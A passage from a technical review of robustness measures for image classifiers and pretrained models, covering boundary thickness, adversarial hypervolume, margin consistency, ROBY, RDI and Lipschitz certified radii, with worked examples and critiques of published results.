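Because ψ is a reciprocal, averaging it also lets one very stable input outweigh a very unstable one. Suppose one classifier has maximum divergences of 0.001 and 0.1 on two inputs, and another has 0.004 on both. The first classifier's average ψ is 505 and the second's is 250, even though the first is much less stable on the second input. An evaluator should look at the distribution of ψ over the inputs, or at least its lower percentiles.

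### Boundary thickness

Boundary thickness is the width of the region of input space where a classifier changes from one class to another. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures it along a line segment from an input to a point that the classifier assigns to another class. The thickness is how much of the segment has a small probability gap between the two classes.

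Let i be the class predicted at one end of the segment, x_r, and j the class predicted at the other end, x_s. With gᵢⱼ = pᵢ − pⱼ, the thickness is

Θ = average over segments of ‖x_r − x_s‖ × (share of the segment where α < gᵢⱼ < β).

Their usual limits are α = 0, which is a tie between the two classes, and β = 0.75.

In the worked example, the logit margin m rises along a line by 5 for each unit of distance from the boundary. With two classes, the probability gap is (1 − exp(−m)) / (1 + exp(−m)). The gap reaches 0.75 at m = ln 7 ≈ 1.95, so the band is 1.95/5 = 0.39 wide.

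Yang and colleagues used this procedure for networks without adversarial training:

1. Pick an image at random from the training set.
2. Run a 20-step ℓ2 PGD attack of size 1.0, with steps of 0.2, towards a randomly chosen wrong class.
3. Evaluate the network at 128 evenly spaced points between the image and the result of the attack.
4. Add up the length of the parts where the probability gap is between 0 and 0.75.
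5. Average over 320 images.

This takes 6,400 gradient steps and about 41,000 further evaluations of the network, far fewer than a full attack on 10,000 test images would need. A faster version skips the attack and connects random training images from different classes. These segments usually cross the boundary at a slant, which makes the band look wider. If a segment crosses a flat boundary at 60 degrees to the perpendicular, the measured thickness doubles from 0.39 to 0.78. Random pairs gave much larger values in the researchers' experiments, but the ranking of training methods stayed the same.

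Thickness also depends on the pixel scale. Yang and colleagues divided the pixel values by their standard deviation, about 0.2, before measuring. Their thicknesses are therefore about five times as large as they would be on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

### Thickness and distance

Yang and colleagues prove that thickness equals the input margin when x_s is the nearest boundary point and the limits are 0 and 1. The whole segment then counts, so thickness is the segment's full length, which is the distance to the boundary. With an upper limit of 0.75, thickness excludes any part of the segment where the confidence gap between the two classes is 0.75 or more, so it can be smaller than the margin.

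In the worked example, inputs on the line at distances of 0.4 and 1 from the boundary both have a thickness of 0.39, because the score depends on how fast the probabilities change near the boundary, not on how far away the input is. Rescaling the logits can widen the band without moving the boundary.

The thickness can fall as the input margin grows. An attack of size 1.0 that starts 1.2 from the boundary stops 0.2 short of it, so the segment contains only 0.19 of the band. An attack that starts 1.5 away never enters the band, and the input contributes zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measured thickness shrinks when the attack is too small. To compare robust networks, an evaluator should lengthen each segment until it crosses the whole band, and report how many segments fail to cross it.

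Thickness also depends on the direction the attack finds. In the ReLU example, an attack from (1, 0.5) moves down and to the left, where the band is 0.39 wide. The nearest boundary lies to the right, where the slope is steeper and the band is 0.11 wide. If a segment crosses the boundary several times, the widths add up, so four bands of 0.1 have the same total as one band of 0.4. Yang and colleagues give a similar example to justify using an attack rather than random pairs.

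### Evidence for boundary thickness

In the first experiment, networks trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the thinnest boundaries. Standard training produced thicker ones, and mixup produced the thickest. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportions. Accuracy on images with 15 common kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, rose in the same order for every architecture tested.

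The results for mixup show that robustness to common corruptions does not imply robustness to attacks. Yang and colleagues developed noisy mixup to thicken the boundary further. It also blends images with pure noise and assigns the noise to an extra class.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD at 4/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
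| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 25.7% | 11.7% |

Accuracy is higher with the thicker boundary in both tests, but a network with 2.0 per cent accuracy under attack is not robust. The results for noisy mixup could fall further, since 20-step PGD was the only attack that used the defended network's own gradients.

The link between mixup and thickness is partly built into the training. If a network fits the blended labels perfectly, its probability gap changes evenly from 1 to −1 along the segment between two training images of different classes. The gap is then between 0 and 0.75 along 37.5 per cent of the segment. This figure does not measure the effect of small perturbations that leave the segment, where an attacker can look for a steeper direction.

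The second experiment is more relevant to adversarial robustness. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied one setting at a time: the initial learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, and cutout, which hides part of each image. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher accuracy under attack on test images and a smaller robust generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy under attack on the training and test images.

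The mean input margin did not separate these networks by robustness, which the researchers took as evidence that thickness is the better measure. But they estimated the margin only along the direction of one attack, so a poor estimate may explain part of the failure. They did not test a margin estimated from several minimum-norm attacks.

A small generalisation gap also does not imply robustness. A network with 40 per cent accuracy under attack on training images and 38 per cent on test images has a gap of 2 points. Another with 90 and 50 per cent has a gap of 40 points but is more robust on test images.

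*Fantastic Robustness Measures*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, tests how well measures of this kind predict the robust generalisation gap on more than 1,300 CIFAR-10 networks and over 100 from RobustBench. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites that study, among others, for strong negative correlations between the gap and measures of margin and smoothness. It infers that increasing the margin beyond some point may worsen robust generalisation. A correlation within one family of ResNet-18 networks is therefore weak support for using thickness to compare networks in general.

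### Adversarial hypervolume

Neither divergence nor thickness describes how confidence falls as the budget grows. Guo and colleagues proposed adversarial hypervolume for this purpose. For an input with true class y, let F(z) be the smallest probability gap that an attacker can force with a budget of z:

F(z) = max(0, min over ‖δ‖ ≤ z of [p_y(x + δ) − max over k ≠ y of pₖ(x + δ)]).

F falls or stays level as the budget grows, and it is zero once the attacker can cause an error. The hypervolume is the average of F over budgets from 0 to ε, which N equal steps approximate:

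AH = [F(ε/N) + F(2ε/N) + … + F(ε)] / N.

The term "hypervolume" comes from multi-objective optimisation. The attacker wants both a small perturbation and low confidence, and the hypervolume is the area under the curve of the best available trade-offs between the two.

The second version of the paper uses ten budgets and a version of APGD that reduces the probability gap:

1. Attack the input with a budget of ε/N for 20 steps and record the smallest probability gap.
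2. Repeat with budgets of 2ε/N, 3ε/N and so on up to ε.
3. Once an attack succeeds, record zero for that budget and all larger ones.
4. Average the N values, and then average over the test set.

The pseudocode gives the attack a budget of ε/N every time, which appears to be a misprint, since the text describes budgets that increase up to ε. If an attack with a larger budget finds a higher gap than an earlier attack did, the evaluator should keep the lower value, because the earlier perturbation is still allowed.

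The method needs at most 200 attack steps per image, and fewer when an attack succeeds early. Guo and colleagues found that the approximation error was negligible with more than ten budgets, based on a calculation with 20 budgets. The sum uses the gap at the end of each budget interval, so it underestimates the area under a falling curve. Weak attacks overestimate each gap, which raises the sum, so the computed hypervolume is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true area. Scores are comparable only if they use the same number of budgets and the same attack.

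### Why a surviving model can score lower

Suppose two models start with the correct decision on an input, and the evaluator uses four equal budget steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case gap, model A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Worst-case gap, model B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Model A has the higher hypervolume, even though an attack defeats it at the last step and model B keeps the correct decision over the whole budget. If every test input behaved like this one, accuracy under attack at the full budget would be zero for model A and 100 per cent for model B.

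Splitting the score into two factors explains the result:

AH = (average accuracy under attack over the N budgets) × (average gap where the decision is still correct).

The score multiplies the fraction of steps classified correctly, which measures robustness within the budget, by the average gap, which measures confidence. Model A is correct at three of the four steps with an average gap of 0.4, so it scores 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. Model B is correct at all four with an average gap of 0.24, so it scores 1 × 0.24 = 0.24. A model can therefore outscore one that makes fewer errors if it is sufficiently more confident.

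### Rank reversals on CIFAR-10

The same reversal occurs in Guo and colleagues' results for real networks. These are the ℓ∞ figures in the second version of the paper for nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, Wang | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.4286 |
| WideResNet-70-16, Rebuffi | 88.54% | 66.04% | 0.4395 |
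| WideResNet-34-10, Huang (averaged weights) | 91.23% | 64.57% | 0.4978 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Huang | 90.56% | 63.55% | 0.4992 |
| WideResNet-28-10, Rebuffi | 87.33% | 62.37% | 0.3936 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Sehwag | 86.68% | 61.77% | 0.4993 |
| ResNet-18, Rade | 86.86% | 57.71% | 0.3641 |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag | 84.59% | 57.13% | 0.4292 |
| ResNet-18, Guo | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.4622 |

The Wang network has the highest accuracy under attack but only the seventh-highest hypervolume. The Sehwag WideResNet has the highest hypervolume, although its accuracy under attack is more than 10 points lower. Among the nine adversarially trained networks, the two measures disagree about which network is more robust in 19 of the 36 possible pairs, so they agree no more often than chance. Guo and colleagues nonetheless describe the measures as generally consistent, and both do separate these nine networks from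 an undefended one, which has zero accuracy under attack and a hypervolume of 0.0611.

In the first version of the paper, Guo and colleagues reported 72.35 per cent accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.7019 for the Wang network, against 60.27 per cent and 0.7502 for the Sehwag WideResNet. They calculated those hypervolumes with a different measure of confidence, 1 + ln(p_y)/ln(K). With ten classes, this measure is still 0.70 at a boundary point where two classes each have a probability of 0.5, and it can remain positive after the decision has changed. The probability gap is better because it is zero on the boundary.

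The Wang network's accuracy and hypervolume in the second version seem to be left over from the first. Both match the first version's figures for the probability gap to every printed digit, while the other networks' figures changed. This does not explain the reversal, because the Wang network still leads the Sehwag network by 7 points under the full AutoAttack, and a stronger attack on the Wang network could only lower its hypervolume.

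### Testing the explanation

Guo and colleagues suggested two reasons for the mismatch. More robust networks might favour easy images and be less confident about difficult ones, or they might be less confident everywhere, which could be a sign of robustness. The published figures allow a rough test of both.

Accuracy at each of the ten budgets must lie between the clean accuracy and the accuracy at the full budget. For the Wang network, the first factor of the hypervolume is therefore between 0.72 and 0.92, and the average gap on correct decisions is between 0.46 and 0.59. For the Sehwag WideResNet, the average gap is between 0.58 and 0.81. If accuracy falls evenly with the budget, the two factors are approximately as follows:

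| Network | Average accuracy over the ten budgets | Average gap where correct | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, Wang | 81% | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| WideResNet-34-10, Sehwag | 73% | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The Wang network is right more often but less confident when it is right, so lower confidence accounts for the reversal, in line with the second explanation. The figures do not show that low confidence is a sign of robustness. If it were, networks would have a lower hypervolume because of it.

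The explanation based on easy and difficult images fits less well. Under that explanation, the hypervolume should vary more from image to image for the Wang network, but its standard deviation is 0.30 for the Wang network and 0.40 for the Sehwag network. Images that a network misclassifies without any perturbation have a hypervolume of zero. Leaving them out lowers the standard deviations to 0.28 and 0.37, so the hypervolume still varies more for the Sehwag network. A direct test would compare the gaps on the same easy and difficult images.

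An experiment with training data shows the effect of confidence more clearly. When Guo and colleagues removed synthetic images from the training set of their own ResNet-18, its accuracy under attack fell from 54.70 to 40.84 per cent, but its hypervolume rose from 0.4622 to 0.5626, higher than that of any network in the table of nine. They attributed the rise to overconfidence, and the factors that make up the score are consistent with this. Average accuracy over the ten budgets cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 86.60 per cent, so the average gap on correct decisions must be at least 0.65 to give a hypervolume of 0.5626.

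On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, an undefended ResNet-50 had 26.98 per cent accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.3093. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 49.00 per cent accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.2424. The undefended network's accuracy is suspiciously high, given that five steps of PGD at 8/255 fooled a standard ResNet-50 on every image in Rossolini's study. The attack was probably too weak, which would inflate both the accuracy and the hypervolume.

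Guo and colleagues also recommend hypervolume for comparing weak defences whose accuracies under attack are all close to zero, but their results do not support this use. JPEG compression raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack from zero to 3.19 per cent, yet its reported hypervolume was 0.0001, compared with 0.0611 without a defence. The second version of the paper changed the figure for the undefended network, which had been 0.0000 in the first, but kept the figures for JPEG and two other image transformations. The table therefore seems to mix two calculations, and it cannot show whether the transformations help.

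An evaluator who computes the hypervolume already has the results needed to report its two factors separately, which lets readers see a loss of accuracy even when confidence is high. Accuracy at the ten budgets gives ten points on the robustness curve, and the average gap on correct decisions measures how confident the network remains under attack.

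## Predicting vulnerability from the confidence of unperturbed inputs

Measuring an input's margin takes hundreds or thousands of passes through a network, whereas computing its logits takes one. If the logits of an unperturbed input indicated its distance from the decision boundary, a deployed classifier could flag fragile inputs as they arrive. No such rule can hold for every classifier, but within most adversarially trained networks, the logit margin ranks inputs fairly accurately by their distance from the boundary.

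### Why a confident prediction can be fragile

In the counterexample by Asante and colleagues from the first section, the logit margin is A at a point x₀ and falls at rate n in a direction u, so the boundary is A/n away. Increasing n brings the boundary as close to x₀ as we like without changing the confidence there.

Each value of n gives a different classifier, though. Within each classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the logit margin ranks all inputs correctly. The ranking can be wrong only if the logit margin shrinks towards the boundary at different rates for different inputs.

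This happens even in the three-class linear example from the first section. The point (1, 0.5) has a logit margin of 5, a confidence of 0.991 and an ℓ2 input margin of 0.5. The point (1.5, −0.125) has a logit margin of 4 and a confidence of 0.982, but its input margin is 0.8. The less confident prediction is safer because its nearest boundary is with class 2, where the logit gap closes at a rate of 5 per unit of distance. The first point's nearest boundary is with class 3, where the gap closes at a rate of 12.

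Asante and colleagues therefore also measured how much the logits change near an input. They made an altered copy x̃ of the image x, for example by flipping it or erasing part of it, and computed ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖₂ / ‖x − x̃‖₂. They used this score to choose which 20 per cent of each training batch to perturb with an attack. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 38.5 per cent accuracy under 50-step PGD. Choosing by logit margin gave 31.9 per cent, the same as choosing at random.

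That experiment tests which images are useful for training, not which are close to the boundary. The score also measures the slope in only one direction, so it can miss slopes in others. In the counterexample, a change perpendicular to u leaves the logits unchanged, and the score is zero however large n is.

### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a classifier margin-consistent if its logit margins put inputs in the same order as its input margins. With m(x) for the logit margin of the predicted class and ρ(x) for the input margin, the definition is

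ρ(x₁) ≤ ρ(x₂) exactly when m(x₁) ≤ m(x₂), for every pair of inputs.

An input is fragile at a budget ε if its input margin is at most ε. They prove that a classifier is margin-consistent if and only if, for every budget and every finite set of inputs, some threshold on the logit margin separates the fragile inputs from the rest.

If the classifier is margin-consistent, we can find the threshold λ as follows:

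1. If no input in the set is fragile, take λ = 0. Every logit margin is above zero, so the threshold flags nothing.
2. Otherwise, let x₀ be the fragile input with the largest input margin, and take λ = m(x₀).
3. Every fragile input has an input margin of at most ρ(x₀). By consistency its logit margin is at most λ, so the threshold flags it.
4. Every other input has an input margin above ρ(x₀). By consistency its logit margin is above λ, so the threshold leaves it alone.

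For the other direction, suppose that two inputs are out of order:

1. Let x₁ be farther from the boundary than x₂, but with a logit margin that is no larger.
2. Set the budget to ρ(x₂). Then x₂ is fragile and x₁ is not.
3. Any threshold high enough to flag x₂ also flags x₁, so no threshold separates them.

The second half of the proof does not cover ties. Two inputs with equal input margins but different logit margins violate the definition, yet a threshold can still work because both inputs become fragile at the same budget. Strictly, the converse holds only without such ties.

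### Measuring consistency with Kendall's τ

Real networks are never perfectly consistent, so Ngnawé and colleagues measure the degree of consistency with Kendall's τ. It is the number of pairs in the same order under both margins, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Here is an example with five inputs:

| Input | Input margin, in units of 1/255 | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|
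| A | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 5 | 1.1 |
| C | 9 | 2.6 |
| D | 12 | 2.0 |
| E | 20 | 3.8 |

Five inputs make ten pairs. Nine pairs are in the same order in both rankings and only C and D are reversed, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, which is 90 per cent here.

Whether a reversed pair causes errors depends on the perturbation budget. At 8/255, a threshold of 1.5 separates the fragile inputs A and B from the rest without error. At 10/255, C is also fragile, and any threshold that flags C wrongly flags D as well.

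A second measure, the AUROC, describes detection at one budget. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile input has a lower logit margin than a randomly chosen robust one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. In the example, the AUROC is 100 per cent at 8/255 and 83 per cent at 10/255, where the fragile input has the lower margin in five of the six pairs of a fragile and a robust input.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

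Ngnawé and colleagues compared logit margins with their FAB measurements of the input margin for the 32 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks described earlier. For all but two of them, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. These are some of the results at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Network | Data set | τ | AUROC | Robust inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of fragile ones | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
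| PreActResNet-18, Rade | CIFAR-100 | 0.85 | 98.01% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-18, Addepalli | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 97.86% | 13.3% | 51.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Wang | CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 96.82% | 17.6% | 67.3% |
| XCiT-M12, Debenedetti | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 94.31% | 32.8% | 57.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, Xu | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 83.30% | 83.4% | 63.9% |
| WideResNet-28-4, Ding | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 67.49% | 82.6% | 41.4% |

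The AUROC is high even where τ is around 0.7, because many reversed pairs lie on the same side of the budget, so they do not affect detection. Consistency is unrelated to robustness. The Rade network has the highest τ in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 inputs are fragile, and the Wang network's threshold flags 380 of them. It also flags 106 of the 600 robust inputs, so more than a fifth of its warnings are false, and it misses 20 fragile inputs. The threshold is good enough for choosing which inputs to test with a full attack or a formal check, but not for declaring the rest safe.

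The two exceptions are networks by Ding and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. The paper's main results table credits the first to Wu and colleagues, but the text and a later table credit it to Ding and colleagues. The second is the network with 93.69 per cent clean accuracy from the section on accuracy under attack. Both groups used training methods designed to enlarge input margins directly, which might change the slope more around some inputs than others and so disturb the ranking. The study does not test this, and two networks are too few to establish a cause.

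The results apply only to adversarially trained networks. In an ordinary network almost every input is fragile at 8/255, so a detector has few robust inputs to separate from the fragile ones. The results also rely on distances from one attack. Random errors in those distances would usually weaken the correlation, but an attack that performed worse on confident inputs would exaggerate it.

### Where the ranking comes from

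The distance formula for linear classifiers, applied to a network's last layer, gives the exact distance to the decision boundary in feature space. The logit margin is proportional to that distance only if the classes' weight vectors are all equally far apart. The weight vectors in the three-class linear example are not equally far apart. Dividing each logit gap by the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors would rank that example's two points correctly.

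This correction made little difference for the CIFAR-10 networks, raising τ from 0.28 to 0.32 for the Ding network and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the Xu network. Most of their inconsistency must therefore arise in the earlier layers.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when those layers act as a local isometry, meaning that they preserve distances up to a constant factor κ, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary:

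‖x − x′‖ = κ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖,

where h(x) stands for the features of x. The nearest boundary point in the input space then corresponds to the nearest one in feature space, and the input margin is κ times the distance there. For the ranking to hold, κ must be the same around every input. A Lipschitz constant does not ensure this, because it limits how steep the slope can be, not how much it varies below that limit.

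The evidence for the hypothesis is indirect. The researchers measured the distance in feature space between each input and its closest adversarial example, and found that this distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin. Both correlations would follow from a local isometry, but they do not show that κ is constant.

### Learning a pseudo-margin

The features of an inconsistent network may still contain information about distance that the logit margin loses. To recover it, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features, and they call its output a pseudo-margin. The small network had five layers of 512 neurons. They used 5,000 training images with measured margins, 1,000 of them for validation.

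| Network | Score | τ | AUROC | Robust inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Ding | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| Xu | Logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

The pseudo-margin is a clear improvement, although it still flags half of the Ding network's robust inputs as vulnerable. At test time it takes one forward pass and a small extra calculation, but its training still depends on an attack to measure 5,000 distances. If that attack overestimates some distances, training carries those errors into the pseudo-margin.

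The logit margin can also reduce the number of attacks needed in an ordinary evaluation. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images, chose the logit-margin threshold that best reproduced the accuracy under attack on those images, and then counted the correctly classified test images above it. This estimated accuracy under attack well for the consistent networks but not for the two exceptions. An evaluator should compare the result with the plain average over the 500 attacked images, which has a standard error of only about 2.2 percentage points when accuracy is 60 per cent.

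### Ranking inputs does not rank networks

A high τ means that the logit margin ranks one network's inputs well by robustness, but networks with similar τ can need very different thresholds. The threshold that caught 95 per cent of the fragile inputs was 1.69 for a WideResNet-28-10 by Pang and colleagues (τ = 0.78) and 11.04 for a ResNet-18 that Ngnawé and colleagues trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues (τ = 0.75). A logit margin of 5 is therefore well above the threshold in the first network and well below it in the second.

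Comparing raw logit margins could easily favour the ResNet-18, which has only 36.9 per cent accuracy under attack, over the WideResNet, which has 61.0 per cent. Dividing all logits by a temperature would change the thresholds but not τ or the AUROC. To compare two networks by their logit margins, an evaluator would first have to measure input margins on a sample from each and work out a separate conversion for each network, and those input margins would already give a better comparison.

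### ROBY

Two other scores are meant to compare whole networks without attacking them. Both treat the outputs of a late layer as points and measure how tightly each class clusters and how far apart the clusters are. If the clusters are tight and well separated, most inputs should be far from the decision boundary in feature space.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, compute the centre cₖ of each class and the mean distance aₖ from its points to that centre. For two classes i and j, the score is

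ROBYᵢⱼ = aᵢ + aⱼ − ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖,

with distances rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The network's score is the average over all pairs of classes, and a lower score should mean more robustness. One of the published equations replaces aₖ with 1 minus the rescaled distance, which would make tight clusters raise the score. The pseudocode uses the distance itself, as here.

Chen and colleagues tested ten undefended architectures on each of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The correlation between ROBY and the success rate of PGD ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, and computing ROBY took about 1 per cent of the attack's time. On all three data sets, ROBY ranked the ten networks in the same order as their attack success rates.

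The ROBY results for adversarial training are much less convincing. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training changed the ROBY score of a ResNet-50 from 0.4138 to 0.4133 and of a ResNet-101 from 0.2088 to 0.2061, and slightly worsened that of a MobileNetV2. The differences between architectures were far larger. The undefended ResNet-101 scored better than nine of the ten adversarially trained networks, so an evaluator who relied on ROBY would probably choose a network with almost no robustness.

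### RDI

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, trained their own networks and could not reproduce the close match between ROBY and attack success. In their published results, Kendall's τ for the two measures ranges from −0.07 to 0.07 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is no better than chance. They blame the rescaling, which uses the smallest and largest distances within each network and so removes the common scale needed to compare networks.

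Their own score, the Robustness Difference Index, avoids this step. IntraD is the mean distance from the points of a class to its centre, averaged over the classes. InterD is the mean distance from the class centres to their common centre. The score is

RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean more robustness. For example, if InterD = 3 and IntraD = 1.2, RDI is (3 − 1.2)/3 = 0.6. Scaling all features by the same factor does not change RDI. Song and colleagues assign points to classes by the network's predictions, not the true labels. They describe the features as the output of the penultimate layer but give them one coordinate per class, as logits have, so anyone who reproduces the score should check the code.

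RDI took 4.4 seconds on average and PGD took 133. ROBY slows down as the number of classes grows because it compares every pair. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, and ROBY took 220 seconds, compared with 9 for RDI.

On all five image data sets and one of spoken words, RDI ranked the networks in exactly the order of their average accuracy under attack. Each comparison included only five to seven undefended networks, and clean accuracy sometimes did just as well. These are the CIFAR-100 results:

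| Network | Clean accuracy | RDI | Average accuracy under four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.5% | 0.124 | 12.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 66.5% | 0.158 | 14.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.3% | 0.356 | 16.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 0.372 | 18.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 71.0% | 0.388 | 20.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 73.6% | 0.393 | 21.7% |

Clean accuracy ranks the classifiers in the same order as RDI here, but not on CIFAR-10, where AlexNet had the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack. RDI must therefore measure something more than clean accuracy.

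The attacks were also too weak to be a good standard. On CIFAR-10 the stated budget was 0.1, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting value. The undefended networks kept between 9 and 27 per cent of their accuracy under this attack, whereas an undefended network on RobustBench keeps none at a budget of 8/255 (0.031). The experiments may therefore show that RDI predicts how quickly a weak attack succeeds, not how far away the decision boundary is.

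RDI rose after adversarial training for almost every network, but Song and colleagues did not test whether it can rank adversarially trained networks by accuracy under attack, a ranking that most evaluations need.

RDI and ROBY also have a more basic limit that no test of that kind could remove. They depend only on a network's outputs at unperturbed inputs, so two networks with the same outputs there get the same score, even if one has a boundary right next to each input. The ReLU added to the worked example in the first section has this effect.

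Long training may cause problems for both these scores and the logit margin. Ngnawé and colleagues point to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point as training continues long after the network fits the data perfectly. RDI would then approach its maximum of 1 without any guarantee of robustness, and the logit margins within a class would become nearly equal, making them less useful for ranking inputs.

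### Perturbation consistency

An evaluator can use a few extra forward passes to check whether a prediction stays the same when the input is altered slightly. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests this idea with six mild changes: a rotation by 2 degrees, 10 per cent more brightness, 10 per cent more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The consistency score is the average of two quantities: the share of changes that leave the predicted class the same, and 1 minus the mean change in confidence.

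The main experiments used the score to detect wrong predictions, which is a different task from finding inputs near the boundary. For convolutional networks with frozen features, the score had an AUROC of 81.9 per cent, compared with 87.6 per cent for ordinary softmax confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

To find out why, the researchers grouped images with similar logit margins and checked whether the six changes moved the logits of wrongly classified images more than those of correctly classified ones. There was hardly any difference, with an AUROC of 51.5 per cent, close to guessing. The images whose predicted class changed were mostly those with small logit margins, which were already known from the first forward pass.

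The same reasoning leads to a prediction that needs only one forward pass per test image. It relies on the √2 bound from the first section on how far the logit vector must move before the prediction can change:

1. Take a set of unlabelled calibration images from the same source as the test images.
2. For each one, apply the six changes and multiply the largest movement of the logit vector by √2.
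3. Sort these values and choose a high one as the threshold. With 1,000 images and an allowed failure rate of 5 per cent, it is the 951st smallest.
4. Approve a test image if its logit margin exceeds the threshold.

The probability that the method approves an image and one of the six changes still alters its prediction is then at most 5 per cent. The highest rate in 84 runs was 0.3 per cent. The method approved 23 per cent of images on average, but only 1.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images for the convolutional networks. The guarantee covers only these six changes, not perturbations chosen by an attacker, and it can fail if the test images come from a different source.

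Consistency was more useful on images that an attack had altered. Under PGD at 8/255, confidence separated unperturbed from attacked images with an AUROC of 2.3 per cent, which means that the attacked image had the higher confidence in nearly every pair. The consistency score had an AUROC of 72.6 per cent. A low logit margin can therefore warn that an unperturbed input is fragile, but a high margin does not show that an input is unperturbed.

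The researchers then gave the attack a second goal, which was to keep its new prediction stable under the six changes. These are the results for four networks at 8/255:

| Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the prediction | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 5 | 9% | 5% |

They conclude that an attacker can rarely both fool the network and stay stable. This looks too optimistic given the middle row, where the attack still succeeded on 86 per cent of images and detection was not far above chance. They did not try stronger attacks of this kind.

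### Correct but fragile answers in foundation models

The confidence of large pretrained models can also fall a long way before their answers change. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this in *FragileFlow*, using CLIP, which matches images with text, and language models that answer multiple-choice questions. They perturb the images with PGD and the questions with typing errors, distracting sentences or a new format. They then record how much probability goes to wrong options when the right one is only narrowly ahead.

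Let Δ be the logit margin of the correct option after the perturbation. Each wrong option's probability gets the weight

g = 1 / (1 + exp((Δ − γ)/κ)),

where γ sets how narrow a lead counts as fragile and κ, here a smoothing parameter, sets how gradually the weight changes. Suppose the scores of four options are 2, 1.7, 0 and 0, and the first is correct. The answer is right, but Δ is only 0.3 and the wrong options share 50 per cent of the probability. With γ = 1 and κ = 0.5, the weight is 0.80, so the example contributes 0.40 to the measured risk. If the first two scores were 5 and 2, the contribution would be 0.001.

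Li and colleagues average these contributions in a table with one column for each correct option and one row for each wrong option that receives the probability. The largest column total shows which correct option is most at risk. The table's largest singular value is higher when the errors follow a pattern, for example when several correct options lose probability to the same wrong one. Adding this singular value to the training loss as a penalty lowered both it and the largest column total, partly as expected, because training minimised the singular value directly. The penalty also raised accuracy on the worst class under perturbation in most settings without reducing clean accuracy.

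Their theorem bounds the risk on new data, but it needs many examples to be informative. With four options and 1,000 examples of each, the bound's sampling term is at least 0.82 at 95 per cent confidence, while the risk cannot exceed 1.

Because raw margins differ too much in scale, Li and colleagues choose γ separately for each model and task, as a percentile of the margins on held-out perturbed examples. They also compute Δ after the perturbation, so the measure shows how close a model came to a wrong answer under the changes they tried. It does not predict from the original question how large a change the model could withstand.

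## From a confidence gap to a guaranteed radius

Dividing a classifier's logit margin at an input by an upper bound on how fast that margin can change gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation changes the decision. The bound is needed because the classifier's outputs at the unperturbed input alone cannot rule out a decision boundary right next to it.

### The Lipschitz certificate

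Suppose a perturbation δ moves the logit vector by at most L·‖δ‖₂, so L is a Lipschitz constant of the classifier. Three steps prove the √2 bound from the first section and turn it into a distance:

1. The gap between the logits of classes i and j is the dot product of the logit vector with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. That vector has length √2.
2. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.
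3. If the logit margin is m, the predicted class leads every other class by at least m. No other class can catch up while ‖δ‖₂ is below m / (√2 · L).

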